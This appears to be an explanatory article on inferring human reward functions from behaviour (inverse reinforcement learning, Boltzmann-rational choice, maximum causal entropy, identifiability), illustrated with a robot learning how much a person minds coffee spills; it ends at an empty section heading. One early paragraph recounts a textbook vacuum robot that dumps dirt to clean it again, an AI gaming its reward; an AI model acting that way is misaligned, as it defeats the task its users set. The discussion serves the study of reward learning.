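# Inferring human reward functions from partial and noisy behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

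## The problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants by watching what they do. The one being watched may be a driver, a pilot, an animal or a person at home, and the observer is usually a computer program that will later have to help, predict or imitate them. The observer infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces an older, related idea in control theory to Kalman's "inverse optimal control" of 1964.

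A person's behaviour is imperfect evidence of what they want, because people act on limited knowledge and make mistakes, and an observer sees only some of what they do.

### A cup of coffee as a decision problem

Ana makes coffee in her kitchen and carries a full cup to her study. A household robot watches her because it will soon take over the job. The short route takes three steps, two of them across the living-room carpet, and the long route takes five steps through a tiled hall. Ana spills a little coffee on one step in ten. She minds spills only on the carpet, and the robot can't observe how much she minds them.

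The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with four parts. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where Ana stands and whether her cup is full. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as take a step towards the hall. The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, such as the one-in-ten chance of a spill. The *reward function* R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in.

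Suppose Ana loses 1 unit of reward for each step and θ units for each spill on the carpet. The unknown number θ is her reward parameter, which determines her reward function. Her average reward is then −1 for a step on tile and −1 − 0.1θ for a step on carpet.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its *value* in a state is the total reward Ana can expect from there on if she follows it. Rewards further off may count for less: a *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward three steps away counts for 0.729 of its size. Kaelbling and colleagues offer a second reading of the same number, in which the whole process has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. Value obeys a simple recursion:

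V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

Ana's walk is short and ends by itself, so we can set γ = 1. From the kitchen, the hall route is worth −5 and the carpet route is worth −3 − 0.2θ. The two are equal at θ = 10. If θ is 20, the carpet route is worth −7, so the hall is the better choice.

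In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards, and searches for an optimal policy, one whose value no other policy beats in any state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions), given an MDP with its reward function missing. If the robot sees Ana go round through the hall, and assumes that she does what is best for her, it can conclude that θ is at least 10, but little more. Ng and Russell had already identified the key issue, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal.

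### Why infer a reward at all

Ana could write the robot a reward function, but people are bad at this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. Ana's mistake would probably be less obvious. Asked what she wants, she says she wants coffee quickly, and a reward function that only subtracts 1 for each step will send the robot over the carpet every morning. She didn't mention the carpet because she has walked round it for years without thinking about it.

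Arora and Doshi give an example from driving. A designer who wants a car to merge onto a busy freeway may reward it for matching the speed of the traffic, then find that it must also keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. The designer has to retune the reward after each such omission. But Arora and Doshi grant that a rough reward function is good enough in many domains, and inferring one is unnecessary when a task has a clear score, as Osa and colleagues observe of Go.

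The other shortcut is to copy the behaviour without inferring a reward. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions. It is simple and often works in situations like those in the recordings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A copy of the expert can turn right where the expert did, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. Errors also compound, because one wrong turn puts the copy on a street with no demonstrations, where it is more likely to err again. A robot that has inferred the expert's preferences (fast roads, few stop signs) can plan a route through streets it has never seen.

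Copying Ana fails even in her own house, because the robot has a steadier grip than she does and spills on only one step in a hundred. If θ is 20, the carpet route is worth −3.4 for the robot and the hall route −5. A robot that copies Ana takes the longer hall route unnecessarily, while one that has her reward function works out that the carpet is better. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function still applies.

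The reward function carries over only as far as the robot has identified it. Ana's trips through the hall show that θ is above 10. The carpet is the better route for the steadier robot only if θ is below 100, and her trips don't show whether it is. Inference also takes more computation than copying. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most algorithms repeatedly adjust the reward function and compute the best policy under it until both converge.

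Inferring rewards can be useful even when the goal is not to do someone's job for them. Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, and a car that must merge in front of another does better if it can predict what the other driver prefers.

A robot meant to help Ana should not adopt her reward function as its own. What she does in the mornings shows that she wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The robot's objective is always to earn reward for Ana, and it learns what that reward consists of.

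Besides demonstrations, there are other kinds of evidence about what Ana wants. If she writes down a reward function herself, even a faulty one (a *proxy reward*), it gives evidence of what she meant. Live interaction, in which she and the robot act together and can respond to each other, also provides evidence. Researchers model this interaction as an *assistance game*.

### Acting on a belief

So far we have assumed that Ana knows everything about her house. Now suppose her son sometimes leaves his bicycle blocking the hall, where she can't see it from the kitchen. If she takes the hall and the bicycle is there, she finds it after two steps, walks back, and crosses the carpet instead. When θ is 20, her total reward for that trip is −11.

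She now faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is an MDP in which the agent receives signals about the state instead of the state itself. Kaelbling and colleagues add two parts to the earlier four: a set of possible observations, and a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′. Since the agent can't be sure of the state, it keeps a *belief* b, a probability for each state, and revises it after every action and observation:

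b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

This update applies Bayes' rule to a world that changes. The sum over the states s that Ana may have been in before turns her old belief into a prediction of the current state. The factor O then weights each possible current state by how likely it makes her observation, and the division rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Ana's belief that the bicycle is in the hall is 0.3, and then she hears the front door slam. She hears a slam on 80% of mornings when the bicycle is there and on 20% of other mornings. The bicycle doesn't move by itself, so the sum leaves her belief at 0.3 and only the weighting changes it. "Bicycle" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and "no bicycle" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Dividing 0.24 by the total of 0.38 gives a new belief of about 0.63.

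The slam changes her best route. At a belief of 0.3, the hall is worth 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−11) = −6.8, slightly better than the carpet's −7. At 0.63, the hall is worth about −8.8, so the carpet is clearly better.

Ana would go wrong if she settled on the likelier state and acted as if it were certain. At a belief of 0.4 the hall is probably clear, but it is worth only −7.4, so she should still cross the carpet. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account. Their model also treats finding things out as an ordinary action. A glance round the kitchen door slightly lowers Ana's reward but gives her an observation, and she should take it when what she might see is worth more than the reward she loses.

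The robot can keep a belief too, about θ, which Ana knows, and update it with the same arithmetic. Each candidate value of θ starts with some probability, which the robot weights by the probability that Ana would take the action it observed if that were her θ. The accuracy of the updated belief depends almost entirely on getting this second probability right.

### Three gaps between behaviour and wants

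One morning the robot sees Ana walk straight across the carpet, cup in hand. Taken at face value, her choice means that θ is below 10 and she doesn't much mind stains. But suppose θ is actually 20. Why would she still cross the carpet?

The cup may have been empty, but the robot's camera sits too low on its shelf to see inside. If so, Ana knew it was empty and chose well, since an empty cup can't stain anything. The fault is in the record, which lacks a part of the state that mattered to her choice. Arora and Doshi's definition excludes this case because it assumes that every demonstration is perfectly observed.

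Or perhaps the cup was full and Ana, having heard the door slam, believed there was a bicycle in the hall. The robot was standing in the hall and could see that there wasn't one. Ana's choice was the best available given her belief, so a robot that assumes she knew what it knew will badly underrate how much she cares about the carpet. To interpret her choice correctly, it has to infer both what she wants and what she believes. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) takes this approach, and makes the problem manageable by assuming that the observed agent understands the basic structure of its task but not the exact parameter values.

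The last possibility is that the cup was full, Ana knew that the hall was clear, and she crossed the carpet anyway because she was thinking about a phone call. By her own standards this was a mistake, and it would still be one if the observer had a better camera or a better account of her beliefs.

These cases are easy to confuse, partly because "partial observability" can refer to data the robot didn't record or to facts Ana didn't know. Osa and colleagues discuss both under that heading, though in separate subsections. Ignorance and error are also hard to tell apart by their results. Whether Ana misjudged the hall or was distracted, she got −7 on a morning when she could have got −5.

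We can distinguish these cases by what would have made a difference in each. A camera with a view into the cup would resolve the case of the empty cup but none of the others. Telling Ana that the hall is clear would change her route if she was worried about the bicycle, but not if she already knew and wasn't thinking. Real behaviour can involve all of these problems at once, as when a distracted person is also half-informed and only partly in view.

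Ana's mistakes can mislead even a robot that sees everything she does and knows everything she knows. Suppose that she takes the hall on Monday and the carpet on Tuesday, with a full cup and a clear hall both times. If the robot assumes that each choice was the best possible, Monday's choice requires θ to be at least 10 and Tuesday's requires it to be at most 10. The robot must then conclude that θ is exactly 10 and that Ana has no preference between the routes, when she was just absent-minded on one of the mornings. The usual remedy is to treat her as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she is more likely to take an action the higher its value, but never certain to take the best one.

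## The noisy-choice model that turns behaviour into evidence

A robot that allows for Ana's mistakes needs to know how likely each mistake is. In the Boltzmann model, a person in state s with reward parameter θ takes action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_θ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ she can take. Q_θ(s, a), the *Q-value*, is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best action.

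When Ana has a full cup, the hall is clear and θ = 20, the hall is worth −5 and the carpet −7. At β = 1 she takes the hall with probability 0.88. If θ were 11, the carpet would be worth −5.2 and she would take the hall with probability only 0.55, because the model makes her more likely to choose the worse option when the difference in reward is smaller.

This removes the contradiction between her Monday trip through the hall and her Tuesday trip over the carpet. A robot that assumed perfect choices had to conclude that θ was exactly 10. At β = 1, the two trips together have a probability of 0.25 if θ is 10 and about 0.10 if θ is 20, so 20 is still quite plausible.

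*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the model's exponential form. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Of all the probability distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so it adds no further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. For Ana at θ = 20, β = 1 means that she loses 0.24 units per trip on average. This makes the Boltzmann model a reasonable default when we know nothing else about a person's errors, but real people also err in systematic ways that it leaves out.

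### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) use this model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to compute a probability for every candidate reward function. They assume the person is trying to earn reward, not exploring, and that her policy stays the same over time.

The method starts with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before the robot observes any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and a prior with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards when a few states are goals. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states.

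The likelihood depends on Q-values, which the robot has to compute from the reward function by planning. To find out how good a step towards the hall would be under some θ, it has to work out the best way to continue from there, which means solving the whole MDP for that θ.

The robot can then compute the likelihood, by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of all the actions it saw. The posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

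P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

With a handful of candidates, the robot can do this for each one and divide by the total. When every state has its own unknown reward, there are far too many candidates, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change to it. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and it accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over many steps, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio, so the robot never has to compute the total over all candidates.

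Ramachandran and Amir proved that the robot minimises its expected loss under the posterior by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward function. They tested their method in simulated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using imperfect programs rather than people as demonstrators, and it recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm.

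### What β does to a single observation

Suppose Ana can choose between two brands of coffee, A and B, and the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Under θ₁, A is worth 2 to Ana and B is worth 0. Under θ₂, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The robot then sees her make one choice.

| | Probability of θ₁ at β = 1 | Probability of θ₁ at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
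| Ana takes A | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Ana takes B | 0.14 | under 0.0001 |

At β = 1, she takes A with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 under θ₁ and 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27 under θ₂. Dividing 0.88 by the sum of the two gives the 0.77 for a choice of A.

Suppose θ₁ is true, and Ana reached for B because she was looking at her phone. At β = 1 the robot favours θ₂, but further observations could easily reverse this. At β = 5 it is almost certain that θ₂ is true, because a person that reliable would hardly ever pass up 2 units of reward. The robot would have to see her take A twice more to get back to even odds.

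More data usually corrects this, but not always. At β = 5, one choice of B counts for about as much as two choices of A. If Ana prefers A but is so distracted that she takes B more than a third of the time, a robot that assumes β = 5 will grow more certain of θ₂ the longer it watches. Too low a β does less harm in this example, since it mostly makes the robot slow to learn.

### Only β times the reward is visible

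β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product. If we double every reward and halve β, every choice has the same probability as before. If Ana takes A 88% of the time, the gap between A and B multiplied by β is 2. She may care a lot (a gap of 2) and choose carelessly (β = 1), or care little (a gap of 0.4) and choose carefully (β = 5). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point in terms of a noise scale, which is 1/β: choices reveal the reward divided by the noise scale, and cannot reveal an unknown noise scale.

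This often doesn't matter for a robot that serves only Ana, because rescaling her rewards doesn't change how policies rank. But it does matter when the robot has to weigh her wishes against her son's, since his choices have their own unknown β.

A wrong β did so much damage in the coffee example because both candidate rewards had fixed sizes, so the robot couldn't rescale the reward to compensate. We also fixed a unit on the walk to the study by setting the penalty for each step to 1. The robot can then estimate β from other choices. If Ana chooses between two tiled routes and takes the one that is a step longer 27% of the time, her β is about 1, and the robot can use that value to estimate θ from her choices between hall and carpet. This works only if she is equally careful in both situations.

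### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives probabilities to whole trips instead of single actions. It describes each trip, or trajectory ζ, by its feature counts f(ζ), such as the number of steps and the number of carpet steps. The trajectory's reward is the weighted sum w · f(ζ), where the weights w are the unknown reward parameters.

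The robot looks for a distribution over trajectories whose average feature counts equal the observed average, f̃:

Σ P(ζ) × f(ζ) = f̃

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 why this is a sensible target. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a robot that matches the person's feature counts gets exactly as much reward as she does, whatever the weights are.

In a house with many routes, many distributions satisfy the constraint. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it favours no trajectory more than the feature counts require. It has the form

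P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. This is a Boltzmann choice among whole trips, with β absorbed into the weights.

To find the weights, the robot climbs the log-likelihood of the trips it saw, whose gradient is simple:

gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | w) × f(ζ)

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. Suppose the robot watches ten trips, eight through the hall and two over the carpet. Each carpet trip has two carpet steps, so the observed average is 0.4 carpet steps per trip. Let the weight on every step be −1 and start the extra weight on carpet steps at 0. The carpet route then has a higher total reward than the hall route (−3 against −5) and a probability of 0.88, so the expected number of carpet steps is 1.76. The gradient is 0.4 − 1.76 = −1.36, so the robot lowers the extra weight. At about −1.69, the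 expected count is 0.4 and the gradient is zero. Spills lower Ana's reward by an average of 0.1θ per carpet step, so θ is about 17.

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues sweep backwards from the destination to get the probability of each action, then forwards to get the expected number of visits to each state. They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 100,000 miles of GPS records and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the most likely route under their model shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route gave 72%, and the action-by-action model used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gave 77%. Five of the seven percentage points gained over the fastest route therefore came from learning preferences, and the other two from the choice of noise model.

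The two noise models can still give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. In the trajectory model, each route has a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver first chooses between two roads with equal Q-values, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The roads branch differently on the way back, so the action model gives the same three routes different probabilities than on the way out. Under the action model, one route can therefore look more attractive than another with the same reward just because of where the junctions are.

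### Why chance needs a different version

So far each route had a fixed reward, because we counted carpet steps and not actual spills. If the robot includes spills as chance events, the environment becomes random. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) offered an approximation that multiplies exp(w · f(ζ)) by the probability of the chance events in the trajectory. They intended it for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

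With θ = 20, Ana's carpet trip has no spill with probability 0.81, and its reward is then −3. With a spill the reward is −23 or worse, and its exponential is practically zero. The carpet's total weight is 0.81 × e⁻³ = 0.040, against e⁻⁵ = 0.007 for the hall. The model therefore predicts that Ana crosses the carpet on 86% of mornings, even though the carpet's average reward is 2 units lower than the hall's. Raising θ to a million would not change the 86%, since trips with a spill already add almost nothing to the carpet's weight. If a robot sees her take the hall on 88% of mornings, no θ can fit that behaviour.

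The error is to treat luck as something Ana can choose. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates this with a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 the other half. In the flawed model, an agent can get the lucky outcome for a small fixed penalty of log 2, about 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) finds the same risk-seeking when a planner treats control as an inference problem.

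Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by requiring that each action depend only on what has happened up to that point. They maximise the *causal entropy*, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given the states so far and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The result is a pair of equations much like the ordinary recursion for value:

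Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The first equation averages over chance before exponentiating, so the carpet is worth −7 again and Ana crosses it on 12% of mornings. The second equation replaces the maximum over actions with a "soft" maximum, which is higher when there are several good ways to continue. It gives each of the three taxi routes a probability of one third, as the trajectory model does. The gradient is still the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. In an environment without chance, the causal and original versions are the same.

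### Other behaviour as choice

Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and many other kinds of evidence about what a person wants as *reward-rational implicit choices*. To interpret a piece of behaviour, the robot needs a set C of options that the person could have chosen, and a *grounding* ψ that turns each option into robot behaviour whose reward it can evaluate. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before:

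P(c | θ) = exp(β × R_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R_θ(ψ(c′)))

Here R_θ is the total reward of a trajectory (or its average, if an option could lead to several), and the sum runs over all options c′ in C.

| What Ana does | The options she had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the study herself | Every route she could walk | That route |
| Picks the better of two routes on a screen | The two routes | The route itself |
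| Pushes the robot's arm away from the carpet | Every push she could give | The robot's planned path, bent to follow the push |
| Switches the robot off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function she might write | What the robot does with it in the settings she tried |

Pressing the off switch has no reward in itself, but it is informative because Ana could have left the switch alone. If she presses it as the robot steps onto the carpet with a full cup, she preferred stopping the robot to letting it cross, which is evidence that θ is large.

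Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can get an implicit option set wrong. Suppose Ana walks over the carpet on a day when the hall floor is wet with paint. If the robot includes the hall among her options, it lowers its estimate of θ. If it knows that the carpet was her only route, her choice has probability 1 under every θ, so the robot learns nothing about θ from it.

When a robot has several kinds of evidence, it can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each, if they are independent given θ. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons in small grid worlds. Demonstrations were more informative at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. The simulated person always chose perfectly, so the experiment measures how informative each kind of answer can be, not how well people give it. Jeon and colleagues also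 point out that the person chooses which kind of feedback to give, so the robot can learn from that choice too. For example, Ana might reach for the off switch when a gentle push would have done.

### Cutting the cost of planning

Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods have to plan again every time they change the reward function. PolicyWalk reduces this work by keeping the old policy until it stops being optimal and then updating it in a few steps, but it is still too slow for large problems.

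Gleave and Toyer describe two ways around this for methods that seek a single best reward function. *Guided cost learning* keeps one policy, improves it slightly after each change to the reward, and reweights its trajectories to correct for the policy not yet being optimal. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* trains a classifier to tell the person's actions from the policy's, and builds the reward function into the classifier. Both have worked on simulated robots with continuous movement, but guided cost learning and the main theorems for the adversarial method assume a deterministic environment.

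For Bayesian methods, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the computation round. Getting from rewards to Q-values takes a full planning run, but getting back takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

So they sample Q-values, which give the likelihood directly, and compute the reward from them to apply the prior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced the sampling with a neural network that outputs a mean and a spread for each Q-value. This was the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on two Atari games among other tasks. The posterior is only approximate, because they assume the uncertainty is Gaussian.

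The 2025 reduction to classification and regression avoids planning by starting from the person's policy. It first trains an ordinary classifier to predict her action in each state, which estimates log π(a | s). In the soft model, differences between these logarithms are differences between Q-values. If Ana takes the hall with probability 0.88 and the carpet with 0.12, the logarithms are −0.13 and −2.13, so the carpet is worth 2 less than the hall. When actions have later consequences, a few rounds of regression separate the immediate reward from what follows. The robot also needs an outside assumption to fix absolute values, for example that the reward of doing nothing is zero. If it knows that the hall is worth −5, it can infer that the carpet is worth −7.

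*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests its method in a simulation with up to 40 actions. The method's mean squared error stayed below 0.5, while that of an earlier method, DeepPQR, rose above 4. DeepPQR bases part of its estimate only on occasions when the person takes the anchor action, which are rare when there are many actions.

The reduction works worst on people who hardly ever make mistakes. If Ana takes the carpet once in ten thousand trips, the classifier has almost no examples from which to estimate that probability, and a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in its logarithm. The reduction also needs the anchor, because without one many reward functions, including log π itself, explain her behaviour perfectly.

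## What behaviour leaves undetermined even with perfect data

Suppose the robot has watched Ana for so long that it knows her policy exactly, down to the probability of every action in every state. It also knows how the house works and how reliable she is. Even unlimited data of this kind would not single out Ana's reward function, which means it is not *identifiable*.

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including Ana's, because every policy earns zero. A robot that assumes only that she chooses optimally therefore can't rule out that she has no preferences. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational can, because a Boltzmann-rational person with no preferences would pick uniformly at random, and Ana takes the hall on 88% of mornings. But many other reward functions fit that 88% exactly.

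### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one family of them in 1999. Give every state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step now adds to Ana's reward the discounted potential of the state she enters and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁). By the end of the trip, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Ana can't choose where she starts, so this changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

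Take θ = 20 and γ = 1, and give the kitchen a potential of 4, the edge of the carpet 30 and everywhere else 0. The carpet route has three steps:

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to edge of carpet | −1 | 30 − 4 | 25 |
| First carpet step | −3 | 0 − 30 | −33 |
| Second carpet step, into the study | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Whole route | −7 | −4 | −11 |

The hall route starts in the same kitchen, so it also falls by 4, from −5 to −9, and is still better by 2. Partway through a trip, every action available in state s likewise loses Φ(s). Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so Ana makes the same mistakes as often as before.

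*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that only one other kind of change to the reward is undetectable when the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same. With θ = 20, a clean carpet step is worth −1 to Ana and a carpet step with a spill is worth −21. She spills on one carpet step in ten, so the average is −3. A reward of −3 for every carpet step, with or without a spill, would produce the same behaviour, so the robot can't tell whether Ana minds stains or just minds people walking on the carpet.

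### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity doesn't matter if Ana is Boltzmann-rational and the robot will only ever act in the same environment, with the same chance of spilling. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that every reward function that fits a Boltzmann-rational person's policy ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward function, as long as the transition function and the discount factor stay the same. The guarantee is weaker if Ana always chooses perfectly. The reward functions that fit her policy then agree on the best policies but can disagree about all the others, which is a problem for a robot that can't manage the best policy itself. Ana's mistakes help because their frequency shows how much worse the other options are.

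This ambiguity can cause mistakes when the environment changes. If Ana minds stains, the robot should take the carpet, because the robot spills on only one step in a hundred. If it has instead learned that every carpet step has a reward of −3, it takes the hall unnecessarily. A reward of ⅓ for a clean carpet step and −33 for one with a spill also averages −3 for Ana, but it averages 0 for the robot. Other pairs of numbers that average −3 for Ana can give the robot any average at all. Skalse and colleagues proved in general that wherever the transition probabilities differ, the data do not constrain the average reward in the new environment.

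Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem. Suppose the robot learned the shaped reward in the table and now plans with γ = 0.9. It gets 30 for reaching the edge of the carpet, but the 30 it loses a step later counts for only 27. The carpet route is now worth −7.1 and the hall −8.1, so the robot crosses the carpet. Under Ana's true reward, the hall would still be better at this discount, at −4.1 compared with −6.1 for the carpet.

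Skalse and Abate showed that even a tiny change in the transition function or the discount removes the guarantee. This is a worst-case result over all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and the part about transitions holds only if the reward can depend on an action's outcome. If the robot assumes that Ana minds only steps and spills, it only has to find θ, and both misleading carpet rewards are ruled out. The robot would have to get that assumption from something other than her behaviour.

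Predicting behaviour in a new environment can fail even when the observer sees the rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but they imply opposite treatment choices for these patients. The data only restrict the AI's preference for one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

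### Watching in more than one environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted what is missing. With n states and k actions, a reward function R(s, a) has n × k unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In the soft model of maximum causal entropy, these can be the values of the states. For any value function v, exactly one reward function produces both v and the observed policy:

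R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × v(s′)

This is the log π reward with potential shaping, where the potential is −v. Ana chooses an action by weighing what she gets now together with what she expects later, and her policy alone doesn't separate the two.

Cao and colleagues proved that a second policy makes the reward identifiable up to an added constant if it comes from the same reward function under a different discount factor or sufficiently different transitions. They tested this in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. With one policy, at a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from six starting points but got the reward wrong. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

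Giving Ana a cup with a lid would show whether she minds stains or people walking on the carpet. If she minds stains, the lid makes the carpet route worth −3 and she takes it on 88% of mornings. If she minds people walking on the carpet, she keeps using the hall as before. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments. An observer who can set any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible.

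These results assume that the observer knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried gave a single reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour. So an observer can find exactly one reward function and still be wrong. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

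### What other kinds of evidence leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined in a single environment:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational choices, with β known | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes of the same action |
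| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, and changes to steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of trips | Changes to steps that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of trips | Changes to steps that can't happen, rescaling, and sometimes any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero |

Comparisons can reveal preferences that observed behaviour leaves ambiguous. If Ana compares a trip across the carpet that had a spill with one that didn't, the robot learns whether she minds the stain or the walking.

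Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. If Ana always says she would rather walk two extra steps than spill coffee on the carpet, the robot learns that a spill is worse than two steps, but not how much worse. It needs to know how much worse to decide whether a one-in-ten risk of a spill is acceptable. If she sometimes gives the wrong answer, and does so less often when the gap between the two outcomes is larger, the robot can estimate the gap from her error rate. This works only if her errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

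### Choosing within the feasible reward set

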